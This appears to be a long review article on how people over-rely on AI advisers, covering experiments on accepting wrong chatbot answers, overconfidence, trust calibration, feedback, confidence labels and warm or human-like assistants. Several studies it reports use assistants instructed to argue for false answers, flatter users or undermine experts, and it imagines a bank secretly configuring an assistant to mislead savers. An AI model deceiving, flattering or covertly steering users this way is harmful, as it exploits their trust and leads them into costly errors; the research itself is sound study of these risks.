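The Next Web's headline figure, a fall from 44% to 3%, is the largest of the five falls, but all of them were large. Without money at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. Only experiment 2 measured confidence. Average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale without money at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 with money at stake.

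About 18 correct answers in every 100 disappeared, so some people must have given up an answer they knew or could have guessed. If people had turned to the AI only when they had no idea, they would have replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers and kept their correct ones.

With money at stake, answering pays only if a person is more likely to be right than wrong. In experiment 2, people with AI were right 17% of the time and almost never declined to answer, so they lost about 38 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without AI. The payments did lead participants to ask for advice less often (4.93 times out of six, compared with 5.44) and give more correct answers. In the two later experiments, people with AI also admitted ignorance more often, although still far less often than people without it.

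Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain these results, because the tool was unreliable. But participants did not know that. Someone whose usual assistant answers most film questions correctly had reason to expect a correct answer here and to be confident in it. The experiments show that people followed bad advice instead of answering "I don't know", but not whether they did so out of reasonable trust based on past experience or because a fluent answer made them stop thinking. The researchers leave the mechanism open.

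### Overrating one's own performance

A person who thinks she has done well has little reason to check. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT. The researchers did not make the AI fail. Dolan (2025) reports in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* that participants scored about 13 on average, roughly three points more than people who had taken the same test without AI. But they estimated their score at about 17.

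A second study with 452 people compared a group using AI with a group working alone, and offered participants a bonus for estimating their scores correctly. The AI group again scored higher and overestimated its score. Among people working alone, the weakest performers overestimated themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Among those using AI, strong and weak performers overestimated by similar amounts. In the first study, people who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question, and often pasted in the question and accepted the reply.

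Dolan reports that ChatGPT scored higher on the test alone than these people did with its help, because they sometimes rejected its correct answers as well as accepting its wrong ones. They would have scored better on average by copying every answer, so intervening more might not have helped them. Their overconfidence would matter more in a decision where they needed to know which answers were doubtful.

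Other experiments have not found the same overconfidence. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their score on a six-question final test. They underestimated their scores whether or not they had worked with AI, by 0.53 points in the group with AI alone and 0.93 in the group without it. The differences between the experiment's five groups were not statistically significant. The kind of help may matter. Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, found that people became overconfident when they handed over judgement in a diagnostic task, but underconfident when they handed over both memory and judgement. Confidence matched accuracy best among people working unaided.

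### Checking in everyday use

People outside a laboratory choose their own questions and have their own reasons to care about the answers. In the chat logs that Biswas and Lin analysed, users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers they replied to, but the rate varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users raised a question or objection in about 71% or more of those exchanges. This tenth included 14.0% of the requests for technical help, compared with 5.2% of the requests for help with writing. Perhaps this is because faulty code fails when someone runs it, so the user discovers the error with little effort.

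Users were only slightly more likely to ask for evidence rather than carry on when the assistant's answer expressed uncertainty.

The logs may poorly reflect the decisions that matter most. Biswas and Lin could classify an answer only if the user replied to it, so they had to leave out the last answer in a conversation, which may be the one the user acts on. The logs also miss any checking that users do elsewhere. One person reviewed samples of the replies that the language model had labelled as questions or objections and agreed with about nine in ten of the labels, but nobody measured how many questions and objections the model had missed.

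When researchers ask users directly, most say they check. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, mostly frequent chatbot users, and 67.3% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. When asked what they always verify, 68.0% chose facts, 51.6% numbers and 36.6% creative ideas. The respondents came from technology-oriented online communities, and about 70% were students, so they may check more than most users. They may also have described how they think they should behave.

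Pyae also tested the common assumption that people who trust a chatbot more check its answers less. The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. It became −0.12 after Pyae removed five people who had given the same response to every item, still not statistically distinguishable from zero. The survey measured trust and checking with a single question each, which makes a weak link hard to detect, but a strong negative link seems unlikely in this group. Someone can trust a chatbot and still habitually check its answers.

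In the Wharton experiments, by contrast, people who trusted AI more were considerably more likely to follow a wrong answer than to replace it with the right one. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the task, so following the chatbot may have raised the trust ratings. They also recorded people's actual answers, whereas Pyae recorded what people said about their habits. Trust may have little effect on whether people check answers in general, but make them easier to convince when an answer is wrong, though neither study tested this directly.

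### Tasks that make the AI fail

In the experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues, the researchers arranged for the AI to be wrong far more often than a good assistant would be. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on three newer models, including GPT-5.5, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. The experiments therefore can't establish how often people end up with wrong answers in ordinary life, and a fall in accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% doesn't show that AI makes people a third as accurate there.

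This argument is less convincing about what people do once they receive a wrong answer. Frequent errors should, if anything, make people suspicious, provided they notice them. The aid in Skitka's flight simulator was usually right, and students still followed most of its wrong instructions. Fernandes and colleagues found overconfidence among people using an ordinary version of ChatGPT. But the Wharton chatbot always gave the most tempting wrong answer, and a less tempting one might have fooled fewer people. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct.

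Low stakes may exaggerate the problem too. Participants in the film experiments received a base payment of 30 pence, and those in the groups without bonuses earned nothing extra for being right. Few people would spend ten minutes looking for a still from a film for that pay. Small bonuses made people more careful, but it remains unclear how much more careful they would be if their savings were at stake.

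The Wharton results can also be used to estimate how reliable an assistant must be before its help outweighs its harm. In the first experiment, right advice raised accuracy by 25.2 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.3. If people responded in the same way to any assistant, one that was right p of the time would change their accuracy by

25.2p − 14.3(1 − p)

percentage points. This is positive whenever p is above about 0.36. With an assistant that was right 95% of the time, people would gain about 23 points on average, even though they followed most of the wrong answers they received. The calculation treats every error as equally costly, which may suit a set of puzzles. For the saver, one wrong answer about a withdrawal penalty could outweigh many right answers about interest.

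## Matching trust to reliability

To weigh an answer about a withdrawal penalty sensibly, the saver needs some idea of how reliable her assistant is. Trust calibration, the match between her trust and the assistant's reliability, has two levels. Overall calibration is how closely her general level of trust matches the assistant's average accuracy. It is perfect if she expects the assistant to be right nine times in ten and it is. Case-by-case calibration is her ability to trust the assistant's right answers more than its wrong ones.

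A person can have perfect overall calibration and no case-by-case calibration. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. His forecasts match how often it rains over a year, but they don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The saver is in the same position if she trusts every answer 90%, whether it concerns compound interest or her own bank's fees.

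*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates how much a user's score can depend on which recommendations she follows. Suppose an AI is right on 20 of 30 two-option questions and a user follows 20 of its recommendations, so that her reliance matches its accuracy. She gets all 30 questions right if the 10 recommendations she rejects are the wrong ones, but only 10 if she rejects 10 that were right.

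*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) explains two further terms from Lee and See. Resolution is how much trust changes when a machine's abilities change. If a developer replaces the saver's assistant with a much better one and her trust barely changes, it has low resolution. Specificity is how finely a person adjusts their trust to different situations. For example, the saver might trust the assistant to calculate interest but not to know this week's rates.

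*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) also requires that the machine's trustworthiness cause the trust, a condition it takes from research on automation. If the saver trusts her assistant exactly as much as it deserves, but only because she likes its logo, the match is luck, and her trust won't fall if a faulty update makes the assistant worse.

### What a user gains by being selective

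Suppose the assistant answers 90 of the saver's 100 questions correctly, and she would get 60 right alone. If she accepts every answer, she gets 90 right. Now suppose she rejects half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, and answers those questions herself. She keeps 85.5 right answers. She rejects 9.5 answers, 5 wrong and 4.5 right, and gets 60% of those questions right, which adds 5.7 for a total of 91.2.

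| What the user does | Answers accepted | Questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0 | 60 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 90 |
| Rejects 9.5 answers at random | 90.5 | 87.2 |
| Rejects half the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones | 90.5 | 91.2 |
| Rejects exactly the wrong answers | 90 | 96 |

Two of these users accept 90.5 answers each, but their scores differ by four points. Being selective helps only a user who is quite good at it. On average, the saver gains 0.6 of a correct answer for each wrong answer she rejects and loses 0.4 for each right one. Because the assistant gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, she does better than she would by accepting everything only if she rejects wrong answers at more than six times the rate at which she rejects right ones.

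The user who rejects at random does worse than the assistant would alone, which suggests that she relies on it too little. But about 9 of her 13 errors are wrong answers that she accepted, which suggests that she relies on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance produces contradictions like this because it mixes two separate problems. They propose measuring reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

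The selective user in the table falls 4.8 points short of the best possible score. If all 9.5 answers she rejected were wrong, she would score 95.7. So 0.3 points of her shortfall come from how often she rejects answers and 4.5 from which ones she rejects. Guo and colleagues' method counts only cases in which the person and the AI disagree, but the subtraction is the same.

They applied it to data from earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered Law School Admission Test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the shortfall in their performance came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In another, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that they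 would have done better in every condition by always following it.

People could also use their own confidence to decide whether to follow an AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which workers follow an AI whenever their own chance of being right falls below a cutoff. Raising the cutoff makes them more accurate until it equals the AI's accuracy. Beyond that point, they also follow the AI on questions they would have answered better themselves. With a 90% accurate assistant, the saver should therefore give up an answer she has a 70% chance of getting right and keep one with a 95% chance.

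The rule works only if she can judge those chances, and people often can't. Jones and colleagues chose quiz questions that many people get wrong, and 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect.

### When accepting everything is reasonable

In the worked example, careful selection gives the saver 1.2 more correct answers per hundred questions. If she spends two minutes scrutinising each answer, that is nearly three hours for each additional correct one. The gain also assumes that she gets 60% of the questions she answers herself right. If the assistant tends to fail on hard questions, she will probably find them hard too. If her accuracy on the questions she answers herself drops below about 47%, she does worse than someone who accepts everything. Not checking is therefore a sensible policy for many everyday questions, even though it means accepting every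 wrong answer.

The argument weakens when the stakes are high. Suppose a wrong answer would cost the saver $1 on 99 of her questions and $2,000 on the one about the withdrawal penalty. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, she can expect to lose 10 cents on each ordinary question and $200 on the penalty question. She has good reason to spend half an hour checking that one answer against the bank's terms and to accept the other 99 without checking.

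The argument also assumes that errors are spread randomly across questions. Suppose the assistant gets 79 of 80 questions about general finance right, but only 11 of 20 about the saver's own bank. It is still right 90% of the time overall. If she looks up only the 20 questions about her bank and gets 19 of them right, she ends up with 98 correct answers. That is 8 more than if she had accepted every answer, for a fifth of the work of checking them all. She can do this because she knows to trust the assistant on general finance but not on her bank.

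Users may be worst at spotting errors where errors are most common. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), people reported that ChatGPT often went wrong on highly specific or technical topics. Most felt they could generally tell when it was wrong, especially on subjects they already knew. One relied on a sense that an answer was oddly phrased. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites several studies that link harder tasks to stronger over-reliance.

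Asking a second AI may not help, since two systems can make the same mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, shared mistakes misled question-answering teams unusually often. Teams also missed 64.5% of their chances to adopt correct advice when one AI confirmed their own wrong answer.

An assistant's errors can also serve somebody's interests. If a bank secretly set up an assistant to sell deposits, the assistant might answer every question about tax and arithmetic correctly and mislead users only about where to put their money. A user who based their trust on its average accuracy, which could be excellent, would trust it too much on the question that mattered to the bank.

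### Learning from feedback

Nobody tells the saver how accurate her assistant is, so she has to learn it from experience. Researchers typically test whether people can do this by varying how trustworthy an AI is and measuring whether people's reliance on it changes. Jones and colleagues did this in four experiments.

In their first experiment, 61% of students switched to the answer of an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row, even though the students had learned the correct answer each time. For the first four conversations, the researchers chose questions that each student had felt very sure about, two of which the student had answered correctly and two incorrectly. The assistant agreed with the student on two of the four. The instructions warned students that the assistant might not always be correct and told them to think critically.

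Students adjusted to how reliable the assistant was. When an always-right assistant disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. With an always-wrong assistant, the figure fell from 56% to 35%, then rose to 61% in the fifth conversation, probably because students had been unsure about that question.

The second experiment, with 128 other students, was identical except that nobody learned the correct answers. The table shows how many students switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

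| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | With feedback (experiment 1) | Without feedback (experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference to students' decisions, even though they rated the always-right assistant as making fewer errors than the other two (3.0 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.0 for each).

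Feedback in the first experiment improved students' overall calibration but didn't help them judge individual answers. In the fifth conversation, they switched to the assistant's answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. Among students whose assistant had always been right before, 96% accepted a wrong answer. On the last question, students were no more accurate after the conversations (47% right) than at the start (51%).

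The second experiment produced nearly the opposite pattern. In the first four conversations, where students had firm opinions, they switched to the always-right assistant's answer in 83% of disagreements and to the always-wrong assistant's in 53%. They could tell true claims from false ones to some extent, yet they trusted the always-wrong assistant no less afterwards. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

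### Confident people and one-line hints

People who are unsure of an answer have little to lose by switching, so the third experiment made persuasion harder. The last question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the greatest confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. In the first four rounds, each of the 420 students had an assistant that was either always right or always wrong. The researchers randomly assigned students to conditions, half of which included feedback. For some students, they also replaced the conversation with a hint, a single message that named the supposedly correct answer without any argument.

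| Feedback and earlier record | Switched after a conversation | Switched after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, always right | 67% | 25% |
| Feedback, always wrong | 21% | 6% |
| No feedback, always right | 38% | 19% |
| No feedback, always wrong | 48% | 16% |

Only about 3% of such confident students would have switched by chance. The record again made a large difference when students received feedback, but without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically reliable. This experiment assigned feedback at random, which removes the worry that the first two had simply recruited different kinds of students.

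Jones and colleagues had expected a good record to matter more in conversation, where an assistant could build rapport, but on their main measure it didn't. They therefore favour a simple explanation in which students learn whether the assistant's answer is a good or bad clue, and conversation separately adds persuasive power. A second measure, the change in students' confidence, gave weak evidence that a good record does matter more in conversation. A good record moved this measure by 37 points in conversation and 18 with hints.

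Two-thirds of the students who had seen the assistant answer four questions correctly gave up a correct answer they had felt almost certain about. This is over-reliance by the case-by-case definition, but deferring to the assistant was reasonable given what they had seen. Feedback had just shown them that they were wrong on two of four questions they had felt sure about, and that the assistant was right on all four. They were misled because the researchers had deliberately made the assistant give a wrong answer this time. An assistant that earns trust through honest answers can therefore mislead more people with a false one than an assistant with no visible record.

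### Human and AI advisers

For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited 386 US adults through an online platform. Some advised other participants, while the remaining decision-makers received advice from GPT-5. Every decision-maker got feedback, and in the first four conversations the adviser was either always right or right half the time. The researchers told the human advisers which answer to defend, and in 48% of conversations that answer contradicted the adviser's own first answer.

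Across all conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with the participant from the start, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. The effect of the advisers' records is clearer in the last conversation, where they always disagreed with the participant.

| Adviser's earlier record | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 90% | 51% |
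| Right half the time | 55% | 45% |

A good record clearly helped the AI but made no reliable difference for human advisers. Participants may expect a machine's past performance to predict its future performance better than a person's does. Or the human advisers may have been unable to explain even the right answers convincingly. When they defended a true answer, they made at least one false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One human adviser claimed that helium makes a balloon defy gravity.

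The 18-point gap is weak evidence about whether people prefer advice because it comes from a machine. The researchers described both kinds of adviser only as "an advisor". Of the people who talked to GPT-5, 94% recognised it as an AI, but those who talked to a human were about as likely to guess AI as human. Their guess made no detectable difference to whether they switched. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for people. The human advisers were also strangers with no special knowledge, and a physics teacher might have done much better.

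In the first conversation, before it had any track record, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and falls when people see errors, rather than building up from nothing. One exploratory comparison did find a rise, from 74% at the start to 90% after a perfect record. The participants had also been exposed to chatbots for years, so part of their initial trust may come from good experiences outside the laboratory.

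### Who can resist a false argument

Jones and colleagues pooled the four experiments to see when people were better at accepting true arguments than false ones. Among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, the AI was only about one percentage point more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Among those who were 90% confident, the difference was about 17 points. This difference came almost entirely from people who started with the right answer, who were harder to mislead when they were more confident. People therefore had some protection against false arguments on questions they already understood, but they don't usually take those questions to an assistant.

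Students who claimed expertise in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others. Those who reported enjoying effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation on the questionnaire. An AI was more likely to persuade a student when it flattered them in its first message. But flattery was not assigned at random, so the AI may have flattered students more when they were already inclined to agree.

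Participants were also poor at working out why an assistant was wrong. After the first experiment, students rated how likely it was that the assistant's false statements were honest mistakes, and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. The ratings were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, respectively, for the always-wrong assistant, and 4.9 for both explanations for the half-right one. The researchers had instructed the assistant to mislead, and it could have answered correctly without those instructions.

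The students had little evidence, which may be why they refused to choose between the explanations. But what a user should do next depends on which explanation is right. If the saver's assistant gets fees wrong because its information is old, she can check fees and trust it on everything else. If a bank has told it to hide fees, she should also doubt its comparison of accounts, its description of the risks and any reassurance it gives about them.

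### How far the experiments reach

Three of the four samples consisted of psychology undergraduates at one American university. The finding that people do not adjust without feedback comes only from these students, because everyone in the fourth experiment received feedback. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and the researchers measured their beliefs immediately afterwards. The questions were two-option puzzles that few people have strong feelings about, so the results may not apply to politics or ethics. Each experiment also used a single model. The five chats took place in one sitting and, in the first experiment, lasted little more than a minute each, so the research did not measure how trust develops over days or months of use.

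The high switch rates are hard to compare with ordinary use because the assistant had instructions to argue for an assigned answer. In the last conversation, it always disagreed with the participant, which left more room for persuasion than a typical exchange does. But an assistant might argue better for a position it chose.

The design may also have removed clues that people normally use. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) had earlier found that people estimating the dates of historical events learned, without any feedback, which advisers were good. Someone can tell that an adviser who dates the American constitution to 1450 is unreliable. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people also come to trust advisers who confidently agree with them, which works well if those people are usually right. Jones and colleagues made sure that their participants were wrong about half of the opening questions,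 so agreement with the assistant was no guide to its quality. Someone who asks an assistant about her own profession has better evidence of its quality than these participants had.

### Why feedback is scarce

Jones and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, people mostly consult assistants about things they don't already know, so they are badly placed to notice errors. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take months or years to appear, and by then other factors have usually affected them. An applicant who follows an assistant's suggestions for her CV and gets no interview can't tell whether the advice was bad or another candidate was better.

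For some questions, such as whether to forgive a friend or why an empire fell, no later result will show whether the assistant's answer was right. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, and cites research showing that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A user who agrees may count that agreement as another success and trust the assistant more.

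The feedback that does arrive can be one-sided. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the saver that she can withdraw her money without a penalty. She will discover the error only if she tries to withdraw it. If she leaves the deposit alone for two years, the advice will seem to have worked, and she will count the false answer as a success. If she rejects a good recommendation, she may never learn what she missed. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) likewise treats calibration as dependent on both what a user sees happen and her ability to evaluate it.

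Even clear evidence of error may change people's behaviour less than their opinions. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of trust in AI in settings involving risk or conflicting information. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), deliberately exposed people to AI errors and tracked their reliance. Their trust ratings fell modestly, and their reliance fell by less. Ratings and decisions have different scales, so the size of this gap is hard to judge. None of the six studies formally compared people's expectations with the AI's accuracy over many cases, as meteorologists do with forecasts. Fike and colleagues also note that users may blame a failure on a temporary outside cause, which gives them a reason to keep relying on the AI as before.

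### Confidence scores

An assistant could make up for some of the missing feedback by indicating its confidence in each answer. This would help users calibrate their trust case by case, provided that the indicated confidence matches how often the assistant is right. Of 100 answers given with 90% confidence, for example, about 90 should be correct.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when this holds and when it doesn't. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice from a supposed AI, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on 10 of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone got only about 26% right.

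The AI rated its confidence in each answer as high, moderate or low. On eight puzzles its confidence matched its accuracy, with high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. On seven it was the reverse, and on the other five its confidence was moderate.

| | Confidence fitted accuracy | Confidence was the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Change in participants' accuracy after advice | +20 points | +2 points |
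| Index of giving up right answers for wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Index of keeping wrong answers despite right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Average usefulness rating, from 1 to 4 | 2.21 | 2.09 |

Each index compares the odds of a harmful response with the odds of the helpful alternative, so a value above 1 means the harmful response was more common. When the AI gave a correct answer with only slight stated confidence, people who had started out wrong mostly stayed wrong. Fregosi and colleagues call this form of under-reliance conservatism bias. They call the tendency to accept wrong advice automation bias, although they had no human adviser for comparison.

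Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed when the AI's confidence was misplaced, because they rated its advice as slightly less useful in those cases. That small difference could instead come from a different mix of labels, since participants rated confident advice as more useful in general (2.48, compared with 1.87 for hesitant advice). Their choices also fit a simpler explanation, that they relied on the labels. They tended to follow confident advice and reject hesitant advice, which helped them when the labels were accurate and hurt them when the labels were misleading. Someone who had seen through the misleading labels would have distrusted the AI when its advice was labeled confident.

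The size of the effect is also uncertain because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle always had the same label. If the puzzles with misleading labels happened to be harder, that would explain some of the gap between 20 points and 2. Reversed labels are an unusually severe test. An ordinary overconfident assistant would be more likely to sound sure of nearly everything, so its confidence would not help users decide which answers to doubt.

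Accurate confidence scores may not be the most helpful kind. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), cited by Fregosi and colleagues, found that an AI that exaggerated its confidence could sometimes improve people's decisions, because people interpret probabilities poorly. Exaggeration might help someone who habitually gives too little weight to good advice, but it would worsen over-reliance in someone who already accepts too much. Some researchers therefore adapt what the AI presents to each user's current trust, as in *Adjust for Trust* (2025).

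These methods all require knowing how often the assistant is right when it claims to be sure. A developer can measure this on questions with known answers, but the result may not hold for the saver's questions about her own bank. To find out for herself, she would have to record the answers it called certain and check how many were correct.

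## Human-like conversation, warmth and agreement

Few people are likely to keep such a record. The saver might instead judge a bank clerk by his manner, and trust him if he listens patiently and remembers her name. Chatbots also hold conversations, so people may judge them similarly, although a friendly tone is no evidence that a claim about withdrawal penalties is true.

### Social responses to machines

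In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who turns a patient's statements into questions. ELIZA searched each message for a keyword and built a reply using a rule for that keyword. If a user mentioned her mother, for example, it could ask her to say more about her family. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

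Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. She evidently felt the conversation was private, even though she knew a program was producing the replies. But this is a single anecdote, and ELIZA gave no advice she could have followed.

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, tested such reactions systematically. He and his colleagues took findings about how people treat each other and tested whether they still held when a computer replaced one of the people. In an experiment on politeness, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who gave their ratings on the same computer rated it more favorably than those who used a different computer or paper, much as people soften their criticism when a teacher asks about his own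 lesson. The participants were experienced computer users and denied that they would be polite to a computer. In another experiment, by B. J. Fogg and Nass, people liked a computer better when it praised their work, even if they knew the praise was unrelated to what they had done.

Nass and Youngme Moon concluded that people apply social rules to computers out of habit, without believing that the machines have feelings. This explains why people respond socially to a computer that converses with them. But the politeness and flattery experiments mostly measured ratings, and people can rate an adviser politely without following its advice.

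### Form, warmth and agreement

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as care or intention, to a machine. Discussions of "human-like" chatbots often group together human-like form, warmth and agreement, though each could affect users differently. Suppose the saver tells an assistant that she wants to lock her money away for two years. The assistant has a human-like form if it has a name and calls itself "I", it is warm if it opens with "Great question!" and a smiling emoji, and it agrees with her if it says her plan is sensible.

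Any of these can occur without the others. An unnamed program could reply "Plan approved", and a warm assistant could point out that she will need the money in the spring. Form and warmth affect how the assistant presents its advice, while agreement changes the advice itself.

### An adviser named Alex

A name is about the smallest human-like feature a designer can add. Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky tested its effect, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner*. In their first study, 301 people in romantic relationships imagined inheriting $10,000 and chose between a riskier fund and a safer one. They were then advised to switch to the other fund and rated how likely they were to do so. They were more willing to follow the advice when it came from a romantic partner than when it came from an automated financial adviser.

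In the second study, 298 people each received advice from either a partner, an unnamed automated adviser, or an automated adviser called "Alex". People advised by Alex were about as willing to follow the advice as those advised by a partner, while those with the unnamed adviser were less willing. Hermann and Alberhasky also measured two kinds of trust: cognitive trust, a belief in the adviser's skill and reliability, and affective trust, a feeling that the adviser cares. Affective trust explained more of the difference between the groups.

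This supports the idea that a human-like form makes people more receptive to advice. It is weaker evidence of over-reliance, because neither fund was a wrong choice and participants only said what they would do with imaginary money. The name also raised acceptance only to about the level of a partner's advice. If the automated adviser chose funds at least as well as the average partner, the name may have reduced under-reliance. Each group had only about 100 people, so the true acceptance rates for Alex and the partner could still differ moderately.

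### Warm assistants and expert advice

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) recorded decisions as well as trust. In the study, 407 adults in the United Kingdom read about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, they decided on the budget and rated their confidence in the experts again.

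The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but the researchers varied its warmth and whether it tailored its explanations. A warm assistant praised the participant's questions and used emojis, while a neutral one did neither. A tailored assistant explained the arguments using the participant's job, studies or hobbies. About 100 people used each of the four combinations.

The neutral, untailored assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone weakened this effect by about 7 points on the 100-point scale. With both, the effect was within 4 points of the neutral, untailored assistant's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So warmth made an untailored assistant less persuasive, but not a tailored one.

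Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references suited a warm assistant but clashed with a neutral tone, and that analogies to someone's hobby diluted the arguments about the budget. Tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and both warmth and tailoring made answers easier to read. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, their separate effects were no longer statistically significant, but the interaction between warmth and tailoring remained.

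None of this made a detectable difference to decisions. Of the people who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the version. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. People deferred to the assistant over the experts whether or not it was warm. This shows reliance but not necessarily over-reliance, because the scenario had no correct answer. It also had no personal consequences, and each of the assistant's standard answers ended by encouraging people to reconsider the budget.

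Participants rated even the neutral assistants at about 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, so the experiment compared fairly warm assistants with warmer ones. A cold assistant might have persuaded fewer people.

Participants who reported more trust in the assistant's competence lost more confidence in the experts, while those who reported more emotional trust lost less. Hermann and Alberhasky's results would suggest the opposite for emotional trust. But the two trust ratings were closely correlated, so their separate effects are hard to estimate, and participants gave them after making their decisions.

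People who reported more familiarity with AI terms trusted the assistant's competence less, yet they were more likely to follow its advice. Yazan and colleagues offer two untested explanations. These people may have overrated their ability to judge the advice, or used it without thinking highly of the assistant. Familiarity with terms may also reflect confidence more than knowledge. Yazan and colleagues cite Tully and colleagues (2025), who used objective tests and found that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it.

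### Warmth and checking

A warm tone could also put people at ease and discourage them from checking. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested this with 199 people and six factual questions, each with four possible answers. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was right on three of the six. Some people saw neutral answers, while others saw the same content with an opening "Amazing question!", emojis and emotional words. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

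Checking varied mostly from person to person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never did. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people opened web pages, consulted another AI or asked the chatbot a further question. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open ordinary web pages. Pyae did not find this link when asking people about their checking habits.

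Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose the chatbot's wrong answer, which would raise a 40% chance to about 57%. The researchers interpret this as an indirect effect of warmth on over-reliance. But the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large, though it fell just short of statistical significance. Warmth may therefore have made people more willing to accept any answer from the chatbot, which would help them when it was right.

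Warmth also did not detectably reduce people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. This can happen because each question had two other wrong options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's answer could still be wrong. The researchers had also picked questions on which search results were confusing. On simpler questions, people who disagreed with the chatbot would probably have found the correct answer more often, making the harm of agreeing with it clearer.

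### Matching personality and circumstances

An assistant can also adapt its style to the user. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) compared this with adapting the argument to the user's circumstances. In the study, 240 people in the United States who had invested in the stock market ranked three unnamed pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The AI defended a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of the participant's preferences.

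For half of the participants, the AI matched its style to their answers on a personality questionnaire. An extravert, for example, might get exclamation marks and emojis. Independently of this, half received arguments that mentioned facts such as their age, occupation, income and household. Neither feature affected the recommended ranking, and all versions used the same information about the companies.

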